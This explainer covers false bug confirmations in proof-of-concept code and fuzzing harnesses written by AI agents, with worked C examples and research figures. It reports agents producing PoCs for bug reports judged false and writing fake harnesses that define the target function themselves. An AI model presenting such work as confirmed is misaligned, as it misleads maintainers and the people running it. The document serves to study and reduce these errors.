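# Unreachable crashes and broken preconditions in proofs of concept written by AI agents

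## What a crash in a proof of concept shows and what it leaves open

A proof of concept (PoC) is code or input meant to demonstrate that a suspected software flaw is real, such as a damaged image file, a script, a series of commands or a short program. A software project's maintainers like to receive one with a bug report because they can run it and see the failure themselves. AI companies and university groups now use AI agents to look for bugs in widely used software, and these agents write PoCs too. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it search a project's source code, compile it, run commands and act on the output.

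The people who run these agents ask them to execute code before reporting a bug, because a model that has only read the source can overlook a check in another file, misunderstand a function or invent the problem. In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a simple bug-reporting agent on twelve large projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite. It produced roughly 2,700 candidate reports, of which 121 were genuine new bugs. If the reports are only text, a person has to check each one against the code.

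Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, who searched open-source projects with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, concentrated on memory corruption because a machine can do the first round of confirmation. A program with such a bug reads or writes memory it shouldn't. It often then crashes, and checking tools catch many of the cases where it doesn't. According to OpenAI's *FAQ* for Codex Security, its bug-hunting product, the system similarly tries to reproduce each likely issue in an isolated container and marks the ones that reproduce as validated.

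How far to trust "validated" depends on what the agent ran. Zhao and colleagues also gave two general coding agents 96 bug reports that they or the projects' developers had judged false, and asked for a working PoC or a refusal. Claude Code (with Opus 4.5) failed to reject 96% of them and Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex) failed to reject 85%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but the result shows that an agent can hand over a PoC for a bug that doesn't exist.

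### Harnesses, fuzzers and sanitizers

When the target is a complete program, the PoC can be a file. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude made a file that crashes GhostScript, a tool that processes PostScript and PDF documents. A library runs only when another program calls it, so to test one, people write a harness, a small program that calls chosen code with test input. (Some papers call this a "fuzz driver".) According to *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a good harness must turn raw bytes into the arguments the function expects, set up any state the function relies on, and clean up afterwards.

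Fuzzing runs code on very many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. The fuzzer generates the bytes, and a harness passes them to the code. In top-down testing, the bytes enter where a user's data would, for instance through a file or the command line. In bottom-up testing, the harness calls an inner function directly. Amusuo and colleagues describe a tradeoff between the two. Crashes from top-down fuzzing usually point to real bugs, but it struggles to reach deeply nested code, which bottom-up fuzzing reaches immediately by skipping everything in between. An agent can also write a harness without a fuzzer, using a single set of hard-coded arguments that cause a crash. Many agent-written PoCs for libraries have this form.

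A C program often keeps running after a memory error. A write past the end of an array, for example, may only damage a neighbouring variable, and the program continues with wrong data. A sanitizer is a set of checks compiled into a program to detect memory misuse as it runs. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, which comes with the Clang compiler, detects accesses outside the bounds of an array, uses of memory after the program has freed it, and several related errors. It typically halves the program's speed. On the first error, it stops the program and prints the kind of error, the size of the access and a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress, innermost first, with file names and line numbers.

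LLVM's documentation says AddressSanitizer produces no false alarms, which is true in the sense that when the tool reports a bad memory access, that access happened. But the trace doesn't show whether anyone would ever call the function that way. In LLVM's test *stack-frame-demangle.cpp*, for example, a function returns element x of a ten-element array, and the main program deliberately passes it a number greater than ten. AddressSanitizer reports a stack-buffer-overflow, as the test requires. FuzzingBrain, a project that audits and generates harnesses, writes that a crash report with a sanitizer trace "looks like ground truth". Its auditors found 14 harnesses in production use that would have produced convincing crashes with no library bug behind them.

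### One function, two versions

For example, a small invented library might read files that begin with a 32-bit length n, in the machine's own byte order, followed by n bytes holding a name.

```c
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdio.h>
#include <string.h>

/* internal: absent from the public header */
void copy_name(const uint8_t *src, uint32_t n)
{
    char name[64];
    memcpy(name, src, n);
    printf("%.*s\n", (int)n, name);
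}

/* public: data holds the whole file, size is its length in bytes */
int read_record(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    uint32_t n;
    if (size < 4) return -1;
    memcpy(&n, data, 4);            /* the length field */
    if (n > size - 4) return -1;    /* do n payload bytes remain? */
    if (n > 64) return -1;          /* version A */
    copy_name(data + 4, n);
    return 0;
}
```

The function `read_record` reads the length, makes sure that the file really has that many bytes left, applies a limit of 64 and passes the bytes on. The internal function `copy_name` copies them into a 64-byte buffer without looking at n at all. Version B of the library differs in a single line. It tests the limit on n cut down to 16 bits:

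```c
    if ((uint16_t)n > 64) return -1;    /* version B */
```

An entry point is a place where outside data enters the software, such as a file parser, a network handler or a public library function. In this example, it is `read_record`. The attack surface consists of the entry points that an attacker can feed, so whether `read_record` belongs to it depends on the program that uses the library. It does if a mail client uses it to open attachments from strangers, but probably doesn't if a program uses it only to read back its own files from a directory nobody else can write to.

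The trust boundary separates data the software must distrust from data it may trust. The file's bytes are untrusted at first, and the three checks in `read_record` are meant to establish that they can be trusted. `copy_name` works on the trusted side of the boundary, where it can rely on preconditions, which are conditions that must hold when a program calls a function for the function to behave correctly. Its two preconditions are that `src` points to at least n readable bytes and that n is at most 64. No comment states either one, and the declared type of n allows any value up to about 4.3 billion.

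Preconditions are part of a library's API contract, which is the set of written or implied rules its callers must follow on valid arguments, the order of calls and who owns which memory. MITRE's *7PK*, an entry in its catalogue of software weaknesses, quotes the definition "An API is a contract between a caller and a callee" and adds that in the most common kind of misuse, the caller fails to keep its end. Public functions have contracts too, so whoever calls `read_record` must pass the true size of the data. A program that passes a four-byte buffer and gives its size as a thousand bytes can crash `read_record`, but the fault lies with that program.

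Suppose now that an agent reads `copy_name`, notices the unguarded `memcpy` and writes this PoC:

```c
#include <stdint.h>
#include <string.h>

void copy_name(const uint8_t *src, uint32_t n);

int main(void)
{
    uint8_t src[100];
    memset(src, 'A', sizeof src);
    copy_name(src, 100);
    return 0;
}
```

The source buffer does hold 100 bytes, so the PoC keeps one of the two preconditions and breaks the other. Compiled together with the library under AddressSanitizer, it stops with a report that, without its memory addresses, has this form:

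```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 100
    #0 __asan_memcpy
    #1 copy_name   record.c:9
    #2 main        poc.c:10
```

Version A and version B give the same report because they differ only inside `read_record`, which the PoC never executes. Software that sorts crashes automatically would also treat them as the same crash. The system in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), for example, identifies a crash by the sanitizer, the crash type and the top three stack frames, after removing frames that belong to the sanitizer and the C library. For both versions, that leaves AddressSanitizer, stack-buffer-overflow, `copy_name` and `main`.

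But a file can trigger the crash only in version B, where truncating the length to 16 bits lets some oversized lengths pass the limit check. Even there, `read_record` still rejects a file with n = 100, as it does in version A. In version A, with `read_record` as the only caller, no file can make `copy_name` overflow its buffer.

### Can crash, reachable, vulnerable

An agent that reports "confirmed: buffer overflow in `copy_name`" might mean that the function can crash, that the crash is reachable, or that it is a vulnerability. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, and the direct call with n = 100 shows only that `copy_name` can crash.

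Almost any C function that takes a pointer will crash if it gets a bad one, even when the code is sound, because C programmers deliberately leave such checks to the caller. Amusuo and colleagues give an example from LibRaw, a library for camera images. Its internal function `crxDecodePlane` takes a pointer, treats whatever is there as a complete image object and starts reading. A generated harness passed it up to 2,048 random bytes, which is enough to cause a crash but doesn't show that a real photograph could cause one. OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's system in which language models write harnesses for inner functions, produced 4,835 such crashes over 1,555 functions, and its own analysis classed about 70% of all the crashes as false positives. This is compatible with LLVM's promise of no false alarms, which means only that a reported memory error took place, whereas Google's analysis judges whether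 the error amounts to a bug in the project.

A reachable crash is one that some input through an entry point can cause while every caller keeps the API contract. Amusuo and colleagues use nearly the same test, calling a crash "feasible" if something can trigger it from the project's external entry points. They identify these as the outermost non-test functions in the project's call graph, the map of which function calls which. A crash can be unreachable even when the function it occurs in is reachable. In version A, every well-formed file with a name in it runs `copy_name`, but no file crashes it.

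The same problem occurs in real code such as the FlatBuffers project, where `flexbuffers::GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that there are two. A fuzzer crashed it with a one-byte buffer. An agent examined the callers and judged the crash infeasible because `flatc`, the project's command-line tool, first runs a verification step that requires at least three bytes. That check rules out the crash in `flatc`, but other programs can also call `GetRoot`. For them, whether the crash counts as feasible depends on whether the function's contract requires them to verify the buffer first. In repeated runs, the agent sometimes contradicted itself on whether to assume that users will call a public function correctly.

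A PoC that runs and crashes but does not show a reachable crash is a false confirmation. By that definition, the direct call to `copy_name` is a false confirmation in version B too, even though the bug there is real. Zhao and colleagues are equally strict when they grade PoCs. If a bug can be triggered through public interfaces, they mark a PoC that goes through internal functions as invalid. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark that compares the bugs coding agents find with those maintainers fix, describes a PoC that skips the public entry point more mildly, as one that "demonstrates the *mechanism* but not reachability". It has a separate label, `unreachable`, for cases like version A, where an internal function's signature would allow the fatal input but none of its actual callers ever supplies it.

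*Revelio* (2026) describes an agent that searches whole code repositories for memory errors and reports a finding only when external input triggers the failure through a realistic attack surface. The paper explains that a crash caused by breaking an internal contract "is not necessarily an exploitable vulnerability". Such a crash may still point to one, so rejecting every finding that comes with a direct-call PoC would discard version B along with version A, while accepting them all would send version A to maintainers.

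A crash is a vulnerability only if an attacker can supply the input that triggers it and the project treats the consequence as a security matter. Many projects publish a security policy that defines which consequences count. *Code-Augur* (2026), another bug-hunting system, judges the two conditions separately. It first requires an input that enters at the program's boundary and triggers the defect, and drops the candidate if it can't produce one. It then compares the result with a threat model, a description of what attackers are assumed to be able to do. Some candidates fail at that stage even though the crash is real and reachable.

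Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic note that many crashing inputs are not high-severity vulnerabilities, so they had Claude critique and re-rank the crashes before human researchers checked them. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, outside security firms reproduce each issue, then assess whether it is a real bug, and then assess its severity. In a 2026 post on exploit benchmarks, Anthropic writes that even a good PoC shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not whether an attacker could do harm with it.

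For version B, the answer to that question depends on which program uses the library. An overflow that writes bytes from the file over a program's stack is a well-known way to take control of that program, so it would be serious in the mail client. In the program that reads back only its own protected files, the same line of code is an ordinary bug that should be fixed.

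## How agents come to confirm bugs that no caller can trigger

Calling `copy_name` directly is one way to get a crash that proves nothing about the library. A PoC can also break a public function's preconditions, contain a bug of its own that causes a crash inside the library, or include an insecure application whose flaw the agent attributes to the library. These mistakes look different in a stack trace, so a check that catches one can miss another.

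### Direct calls to internal functions

LibRaw's `crxDecodePlane`, mentioned earlier, is the `copy_name` problem in real code. Amusuo and colleagues print both the function and a generated harness that crashes it. Shortened and with simpler variable names, the function looks like this:

```cpp
int crxDecodePlane(void *p, uint32_t plane)
{
    CrxImage *image = (CrxImage *)p;
    for (int r = 0; r < image->tileRows; r++)
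        for (int c = 0; c < image->tileCols; c++) {
            CrxTile *t = &image->tiles[r * image->tileCols + c];
            CrxPlaneComp *comp = &t->comps[plane];
            uint64_t offset = t->dataOffset + comp->dataOffset;
            /* ... */
        }
    return 0;
}
```

A `CrxImage` describes a whole image. It holds the number of tile rows and columns and a pointer to an array of tiles, and each tile points to further data for its planes. When LibRaw opens a photograph, it builds this object itself. Amusuo and colleagues had an agent work out the function's preconditions from the source code. It found that `crxLoadRaw` should initialise the object, that `crxSetupImageData` must run before `crxDecodePlane`, and that the plane number must be lower than the number of planes in the image. `crxDecodePlane` checks none of this. The harness, also shortened, is:

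```cpp
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    FuzzedDataProvider in(data, size);
    auto plane  = in.ConsumeIntegralInRange<uint32_t>(0, 3);
    auto length = in.ConsumeIntegralInRange<size_t>(0, 2048);
    auto bytes  = in.ConsumeBytes<uint8_t>(length);
    rawProcessor.crxDecodePlane(bytes.data(), plane);
    return 0;
}
```

LibFuzzer, the fuzzer that comes with LLVM, calls `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput` repeatedly with new bytes. The helper `FuzzedDataProvider` splits those bytes into values of the requested types. Here the harness uses it to get a plane number, a length and up to that many raw bytes. The harness then passes on the address of the raw bytes as if it pointed to a finished image object.

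If the buffer ends before the field `tileRows`, the function's first read runs past the end and AddressSanitizer stops the program. If the buffer is long enough, the row and column counts are random, and the function returns normally without reading a tile when either is zero or negative. Otherwise it uses eight random bytes as the `tiles` pointer and tries to read a tile from that address, which almost always crashes because the process has no memory there. An agent might respond to the first crash by making the buffer as large as a real `CrxImage`, but that would only move the crash to a later line, because the pointer would still be random.

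Amusuo and colleagues call the crash a false positive, provided that all real callers pass well-formed objects. To test that condition, an agent would have to feed damaged photographs to LibRaw's public functions. The model that wrote the harness had a warning, because it noted in a comment there that the target function is protected, which in C++ means that outside code can't call it directly, and explained that the call goes through a public wrapper.

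Calling an internal function is sometimes acceptable. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the FuzzingBrain audit, accepts a crash if another harness that uses only public functions, and follows their rules, can crash the library at the same line. By this test, the direct call to `copy_name` fails for version A and passes for version B, where a file can reach the same `memcpy`. The test is more lenient than asking what the PoC itself demonstrates, since somebody still has to find that file. The paper exempts harnesses written by a library's own developers, who may call internal functions deliberately and take responsibility for doing so, but an outside agent doesn't have that authority. FuzzingBrain's example is calling libpng's `png_handle_IHDR` directly and crashing it in a state that no PNG file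 can produce.

### Broken rules on public functions

An agent that avoids internal functions can still get a false crash from a public one. These two lines break the rule, mentioned earlier, that callers of `read_record` must pass the true size:

```c
uint32_t n = 60;
read_record((const uint8_t *)&n, 1000);   /* only four bytes exist */
```

In version A, `read_record` accepts the length of 60 because it's below both the limit of 64 and the 996 bytes that should remain. `copy_name` then tries to copy 60 bytes from the memory behind `n`, and AddressSanitizer reports a read past the end of a stack variable. The trace lists `copy_name`, `read_record` and `main`. Someone who only checks whether a public function appears in the trace would accept this PoC.

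The arguments can also be fine while the order of the calls is wrong. Suppose the library has three more public functions:

```c
rec_file *f = rec_open(data, size);
rec_close(f);                    /* releases f */
puts(rec_title(f));              /* reads it again */
```

AddressSanitizer reports a use of freed memory inside `rec_title`, although nothing is wrong with that function. Even with the last two lines in the right order, the harness passes a null pointer to `rec_title` if `rec_open` returns one for a malformed file and the harness doesn't check for it. A fuzzer generates mostly malformed files, so a harness like this may crash within seconds and seem very productive.

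Human programmers make these mistakes too. FuzzingBrain's audit of harnesses that run on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, found that one for libpng called functions in the wrong order, which would have produced false crashes.

Some cases are hard to sort because nobody wrote the rule down. *CKGFuzzer* (2024) describes a system in which a language model writes harnesses for library functions and then sorts the crashes. It treats an invalid pointer as misuse by the harness, even if the library doesn't check the pointer. But it reports a bug in lcms, a colour-management library, where a function copies the caller's format string into a fixed buffer without checking the length. The harness supplied the argument that caused the crash in both cases, but the distinction is reasonable. A C function can't reliably tell whether a pointer is valid, whereas lcms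 could easily have measured the string, and nothing in the function's declaration warns callers of a limit.

### Faults in the harness that surface in the library

A harness is a program and can have bugs of its own. One might expect the trace to point to them, but FuzzingBrain reports that the crash more commonly happens in the library, after the harness has passed it an oversized buffer length, a null pointer, an uninitialised structure or an object it has already freed. The following harness tries to save time by allocating its copy of the input only once:

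```c
static uint8_t *copy;

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    if (size == 0) return 0;
    if (copy == NULL) {
        copy = malloc(size);
        memcpy(copy, data, size);
    }
    read_record(copy, size);
    return 0;
}
```

LibFuzzer runs all inputs in the same process, so `copy` keeps its value from one input to the next. If the first input has three bytes and the next has seventy, the harness passes `read_record` the old three-byte block with the new size. `read_record` tries to read its four-byte length field, and AddressSanitizer reports a heap buffer overflow inside the library. The harness has again passed the wrong size, but this time its author understood the library's rules and made an ordinary programming mistake.

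Such a crash often disappears when someone reruns the last input on its own, because the harness then makes a fresh copy of the right size. Sheng and colleagues use this difference to define a harness fault. The harness is at fault if the library calls for each input run cleanly by themselves in a fresh process, but the harness doesn't run cleanly when it handles the inputs one after another. FuzzingBrain's auditors found static state that carried over between inputs in a harness for njs, a JavaScript engine. They also found two harnesses for the VPN software OpenVPN that would have reported memory leaks they caused themselves.

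Language models sometimes invent code that should come from the library, which human authors rarely do. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BIND 9, a DNS server. To test the function `dns_message_parse`, the harness needed a buffer object, which the library creates with `isc_buffer_init`. The model hadn't received `isc_buffer_init`, so it wrote its own function, `create_buffer_mock`, which filled in a field that the real structure doesn't have.

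The compiler rejected that harness, but harnesses with other invented code can compile. Some contain their own definition of the function they should test. If such a harness crashes, the trace can show the right function name, and only the file name beside it shows that the library's code never ran. Yang and colleagues counted how many of the harnesses that passed the usual automatic checks were fakes of this kind. When the models received little information about the library, the fakes made up 10 of 56 harnesses from GPT-5-Mini, 6 of 56 from Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 of 57 from Qwen3-Coder and 24 of 61 from DeepSeek V3.2.

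### PoCs that bring their own vulnerability

Sometimes the flaw is in example code that the PoC's author wrote around the library. Seth Larson, in *The vulnerability might be in the proof-of-concept*, describes this as a pattern he often sees as a member of the security teams of several open-source projects. The snippet contains a vulnerability and also uses the project's code, and the reporter then argues that the vulnerability belongs to the project. An invented example in Python, using a version of the record library for that language, could look like this:

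```python
import subprocess
import records                        # the library under test

name = records.read_name("upload.rec")
subprocess.run("convert " + name, shell=True)
```

If the file contains the name `x; touch /tmp/owned`, the last line runs `convert` and then creates a file called `owned`. `read_name` correctly returns the name in the file, and the PoC causes the injection by joining that name to a shell command. An agent could still present this as command injection through a malicious record file, because the input comes from an attacker and passes through a public function, and the attacker's command runs.

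One way to test such a PoC is to remove the library from it. If the author replaces the call to `read_name` with the fixed text `"x; touch /tmp/owned"`, the command still runs, so the library isn't needed for the flaw. But if the library's documentation promised that names contain only letters and digits, the PoC would show that the library had broken its contract, even though the application also handled the name unsafely.

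Memory errors of this kind are easier to notice. If a C program copies a title from the library into its own 16-byte buffer, AddressSanitizer's trace points to the program's own code. The Python example produces no such trace, and an agent that checks for success by looking for the new file will find it. Some PoCs even give the attacker access to the victim's machine before the demonstration begins.

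Larson describes what he has observed as a maintainer but gives no count, and he writes about reporters in general rather than AI agents. The pattern predates AI agents, but an agent can easily fall into it when its instructions ask for a complete demonstration of harm and the library does nothing harmful by itself.

### Why agents accept these crashes

FuzzingBrain's developers think this happens because a language model can't infer all of a library's rules from a single function signature, and some measurements support their view. Yang and colleagues asked four models to write harnesses for 85 functions from C projects and varied what the models could see. They counted a success if at least one of three attempts compiled, called the real function, ran for 60 seconds without a crash, increased code coverage and passed some further tests.

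With only the header files, successes ranged from 48 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 58 for Qwen3-Coder. Adding the function's own source code helped most models little or not at all. Adding examples of how existing code uses the function raised successes to between 57 and 67, which was the best result for every model, though tied for best with Qwen3-Coder. Examples also reduced fake definitions to 0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5 for GPT-5-Mini and 3 for Qwen3-Coder, but DeepSeek still produced 23. A working harness may still cause unreachable crashes, so the experiment measures the value of seeing callers only indirectly.

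An agent with access to the source code may still not look for the callers or follow what it finds there. The agents that write harnesses in OSS-Fuzz-Gen can search the whole project, but Amusuo and colleagues found that only 38.9% of 908 harnesses from its ordinary configuration followed all the rules that a separate agent had derived for the target function. A model also judged whether the harnesses followed the rules, and the researchers checked a sample of five functions by hand. Giving the harness-writing agents the list of rules reduced the number of crashes by only 2–8%, so missing information about callers can't be the whole explanation.

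Another suspected cause is that the agent stops too early. OSS-Fuzz-Gen ends its loop when it has found a true bug, used up its allowed cycles, or stopped gaining coverage. An agent judges whether the bug is true, so if it mistakes an unreachable crash for a real one, the loop ends with a false confirmation. A coding agent told only to produce a crash would stop with a false confirmation even sooner. This is an inference from how the systems work. Amusuo and colleagues didn't compare stopping rules, and their data don't show how many false confirmations a longer search would have corrected.

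Many harness generators apply the opposite rule and discard any harness that crashes in its first minute, assuming the harness is at fault. This removes many bad harnesses, along with any that hit a real and easily found bug. It also misses faults that take longer to cause a crash. Yang and colleagues took harnesses that had passed the checks and ran each for an hour, and 5–10% of each system's harnesses crashed. They examined these crashes by hand and traced all of them to flawed harnesses.

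The wording of the task may also matter. An agent told to "write a PoC for the overflow in `copy_name`" starts from the premise that the overflow exists, and it can satisfy the instruction by calling the function directly. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues with 96 false bug reports fits this explanation, since the agents usually produced a PoC even though they were allowed to refuse. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the premise from a general weakness in judging code.

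Amusuo and colleagues describe two agents running on the same model. The first, in OSS-Fuzz-Gen, classed 2,785 crashes as errors in the program rather than in the harness. The second had to determine whether each crash was possible from the project's entry points, and it judged 1,696 of them (61%) impossible. The second agent also had instructions to examine the callers, so the new question wasn't the only difference. Still, the model could raise objections that it hadn't raised when asked which side had caused the crash.

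### How often it happens

The 4,835 OSS-Fuzz-Gen crashes mentioned earlier come from the run in which the agents received the list of rules. The baseline run, without the list, produced 5,080 crashes on the same 1,555 functions. An analysis agent with a debugger, not a human reviewer, labelled 3,583 of these (71%) as false. The 71% is a share of crashes, not necessarily of distinct bugs, because OSS-Fuzz-Gen made ten attempts at each function and several may have crashed at the same line for the same reason.

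The true share could be higher. If the second agent's 61% also applied to the crashes that remained in the baseline run, nearly nine in ten of the 5,080 would be false. But when Amusuo and colleagues reviewed 20 of the second agent's analyses, they considered only half reliable, so both figures are rough estimates at best. All of these agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro between July and September 2025.

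Yang and colleagues tested their system, HarnessAgent, on 11 C and C++ libraries. A model selected up to 300 functions per library that looked relevant to security. HarnessAgent wrote working harnesses for 1,854 of the 2,261 selected functions. Fuzzing each harness for an hour found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, so 74% of the findings were false. The developers had fixed 11 of the 15 bugs by the time the paper appeared.

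The proportion is close to OSS-Fuzz-Gen's 71%, but the number of crashes is far lower. HarnessAgent had already discarded the harnesses that crashed within a minute, whereas OSS-Fuzz-Gen's total includes every crash. The results also depend heavily on the library. HarnessAgent found four real bugs and one false crash in liblouis, a braille translator, but no real bugs and nine false crashes in libpcap, which captures network traffic. In libtiff, it found one real bug and eleven false crashes. Yang and colleagues attribute the false crashes to three causes, without counting how many belong to each:

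- The harness called internal functions before the library was in the state they require.
- The harness mishandled memory or other resources, for example by freeing an object that the library still owned, leaving out a cleanup step or using the wrong function to free something.
- The harness passed internal functions invalid arguments, such as a wrong buffer size or a value that the function doesn't define.

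In older systems, the share of crashes that are genuine bugs depends heavily on whether they are counted before or after filtering. The model in *CKGFuzzer* attributed 168 of 199 distinct crashes to library misuse, and a manual check of a 10% sample found no errors. The researchers confirmed 11 of the remaining 31 suspected bugs. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023) reports 33 genuine bugs among 49 crashes, but its system, PromptFuzz, had first removed programs that failed its checks. According to Sheng and colleagues, the share of genuine bugs for PromeFuzz, a 2025 system, rose from 2.7% to 89.7% after a model filtered the crashes.

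The highest false-positive rate in circulation is 94%, which FuzzingBrain attributes to earlier work without naming it. The paper by Sheng and colleagues identifies the source as NEXZZER, a library fuzzer that doesn't use a language model. NEXZZER classed 93.96% of its crashes as misuse of the library and filtered them out. The figure therefore describes a conventional tool's output before filtering, and it doesn't mean that 94% of the reports from AI agents are wrong. If *CKGFuzzer*'s labels are right, 188 of its 199 crashes weren't real bugs, which is coincidentally also about 94%.

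More recent numbers come from QuartetFuzz, a system Sheng and colleagues designed to avoid these mistakes. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to choose targets and study their rules, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the harnesses. The system wrote five harnesses for each of 23 open-source projects, and these 115 harnesses produced 81 crashes. It attributed 44 of the crashes (54%) to its own harnesses, which it then repaired. It sent the other 37 to the maintainers, and additional runs with better starting inputs yielded five more reports.

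Of the 42 reports, maintainers fixed or confirmed 29, rejected 2 and hadn't yet answered 11. The paper gives a false-positive rate of 4.8% (2 of 42), which counts every unanswered report as correct. The 12 projects where the researchers were working with the maintainers, or where their sponsor had asked for the work, are more informative because maintainers answered all 24 reports. They rejected 2, or 8%. Maintainers of the other 11 projects accepted 7 of 18 reports and hadn't answered the rest.

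The paper's summary exaggerates the progress by contrasting "as high as 94%", a share of crashes before filtering, with 4.8%, a share of reports after filtering. The QuartetFuzz figure comparable to the 94% is 54%, the share of its crashes that were the harness's fault even with newer models, a separate step to research each library's rules, and checks on every harness. The maintainers saw few of these crashes because the system sorted them before reporting any.

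FuzzingBrain gives similar figures for two weeks of work on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and the libraries it uses. The team generated 472 harnesses, dropped 52 candidate bugs after its own review and filed 30. At the time of the post, maintainers had confirmed or fixed 16 of the 30 and returned 3 as false. Another 3 were new, and the post gives no status for the remaining 8. Those 16 are 53% of the filed reports, but only 20% of the 82 candidates the agents originally proposed.

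## Finding the entry points and the contract before testing

An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by listing the entry points, deciding who controls each argument, and collecting the contract before it writes any test code. It should write down the results for whichever agent writes the harness. Sheng and colleagues also pick the entry point before they research its rules, because work on a harness that tests the wrong function is wasted.

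### Listing the entry points

An application's entry points are the functions that receive its command line, open its files or handle its network requests. Web frameworks make many of them easy to find. In Python's Flask, for example, `@app.route` marks each function that handles requests to a web address. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a scanner from the security company Knostic that searches for such markers and for code that reads request parameters. The scanner then follows the call graph from each entry point and keeps only the functions it reaches. This left 994 of 18,500 functions in the dashboard software Grafana and 390 of 15,232 in OpenSSL.

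OpenSSL is mainly a library, and other programs can call thousands of its functions, so the list of 390 must omit most of its public interface. That may be acceptable for OpenAnt, which looks for flaws such as injection and path traversal, but an agent looking for memory errors in OpenSSL would need a different list.

A library's entry points are the functions that other programs may call, and a C library declares them in its public headers. The agent in Sheng and colleagues' system first looks at folder names such as `include/`, `public/` and `api/`, and if it's still unclear whether a function is an entry point, it reads the header that declares the function. A list of the symbols in the compiled library is less reliable because it would include internal functions like `copy_name`, which wasn't marked `static`. The missing `static` also allowed the PoC to call `copy_name`.

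To test a piece of inner code, the same agent searches backwards through its callers until it reaches public functions, then prefers the one with the shortest path to that code. On 100 harnesses written by people, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 listed the function the human author had chosen, or one of that function's direct callees, in 91 cases. When the prompt described only a feature and named no function, it did so in 35 of 40 cases. If the search finds no public caller, the system falls back on an internal function, and any crash it then finds must still be shown to be reachable from outside.

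Callbacks can be entry points too. A program that uses libpng can supply its own function for reading the file, and libpng calls that function whenever it needs more bytes. The bytes may come from an untrusted image even though the program chose the callback.

An operating-system kernel's main entry points are system calls, through which ordinary programs request services. Network packets, disk images and USB devices also bring in outside data. One system call, `ioctl`, passes commands to individual drivers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces such a command through an Android sound driver. The command arrives at `snd_ctl_ioctl` and passes through Linux's sound framework to `snd_ctl_elem_write`, which runs `kctl->put(kctl, control)`. Here `put` is a function pointer, a variable holding a function's address, and it points to a callback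 in the driver. Searching for the callback's name would find where the driver stores its address, but not this call.

### Where call-graph roots mislead

Amusuo and colleagues take the outermost non-test functions in the call graph, its roots, as the entry points. This rule requires no knowledge of what the software does. It works well for a program with a single `main` function but less well for libraries.

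Suppose the record library adds a small command-line tool, `recdump`, that calls `read_record`. The function is then no longer a root, although other programs can still call it. In the FlatBuffers case, the agent likewise considered only `flatc` and ignored the library's other users. In another case, one run classified a crash as feasible because three public functions could trigger it, and a second run classified it as infeasible because the project itself calls those three correctly. Of ten such disagreements the researchers examined, four concerned reachability and five concerned how people would use the software in practice.

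Call-graph tools often miss calls made through function pointers. If the graph doesn't connect `kctl->put` to the sound driver's callback, the callback looks like a root, and an agent might treat all its arguments as outside data, although the kernel builds most of them. An agent that starts from `snd_ctl_ioctl` instead would find no path to the callback and might declare a real bug unreachable. Joern, the call-graph tool that Sheng and colleagues used, fails on some C++ projects with heavy templates or many virtual functions, and its replacement is less precise.

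An internal function that nothing calls any more is also a root, though no data can reach it. It's therefore safer to build the list from public headers, `main` functions, system calls and registered callbacks, and to use the roots only to check the list for omissions.

### Who controls each argument

The next step is to record whether an attacker, the program that calls the library, or the software under test chooses each argument's value. Often more than one of them controls a single argument. When a mail client passes an attachment to `read_record`, for example, the client chooses the pointer and the sender chooses the bytes it points to. A project's security policy may also restrict who counts as an attacker.

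Korda and Evron make this a separate step as well. OpenAnt includes command-line handlers among its entry points, but when a model later tries to plan an attack, its instructions limit it to a web browser, with no administrator password or access to the server's files. Under those limits, a flaw that needs a special command-line option wouldn't count.

For kernel drivers, Li and colleagues assume a hostile user and an intact kernel. The user controls the numbers in a request, while the kernel controls the objects, the pointers between them and the callbacks. An agent that trusts the code too much could miss the bug in their sound driver example. The driver has an array of 16 items and rejects any request with a count greater than 16. But it checks the count as a 64-bit signed number and then copies it into a 32-bit one. A user can send −(2³² − 17), which passes the check because it's negative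 and becomes 17 after the copy. The loop then writes one item past the end of the array.

A model asked to test this driver might reasonably assume a count from 0 to 16 and write a harness that tries only those values, which would never find the bug. Li and colleagues measured this effect on 200 warnings from Android drivers, 40 of which they knew to be real bugs. GPT-5.5 wrote a harness for each warning, and Eva, a program that works out, without running the code, which values variables can take, decided whether the error could occur. When the model chose the input values and nothing checked its harnesses, the system dismissed nine real bugs, eight of them because the model had made a range too narrow. It dismissed one real bug when the model had to allow every value of the declared type, and none after the researchers added checks on the harnesses.

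Using the full range can cause false alarms when a harness starts below the function that checks the value. The final version of the system still had 57 false alarms, and in nine of them the harness had skipped a check in a caller. Eva was used to rule errors out, so these nine only left some extra warnings to read. In a fuzzing harness, the same omission would falsely confirm a bug. A sensible rule is to give a number the attacker controls the full range of its type, and to narrow that range only where the agent can point to a line between the entry point and the tested function that does so.

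### Sources of the contract, and what each is worth

Amusuo and colleagues ask their agent to look for four kinds of rule: how to create each input, what bounds apply to it, how inputs depend on one another (such as a pointer and its length), and which functions must run before or after the call. The agent finds the function's parameters and callers, works out which conditions the code relies on, and then checks how the callers build the arguments.

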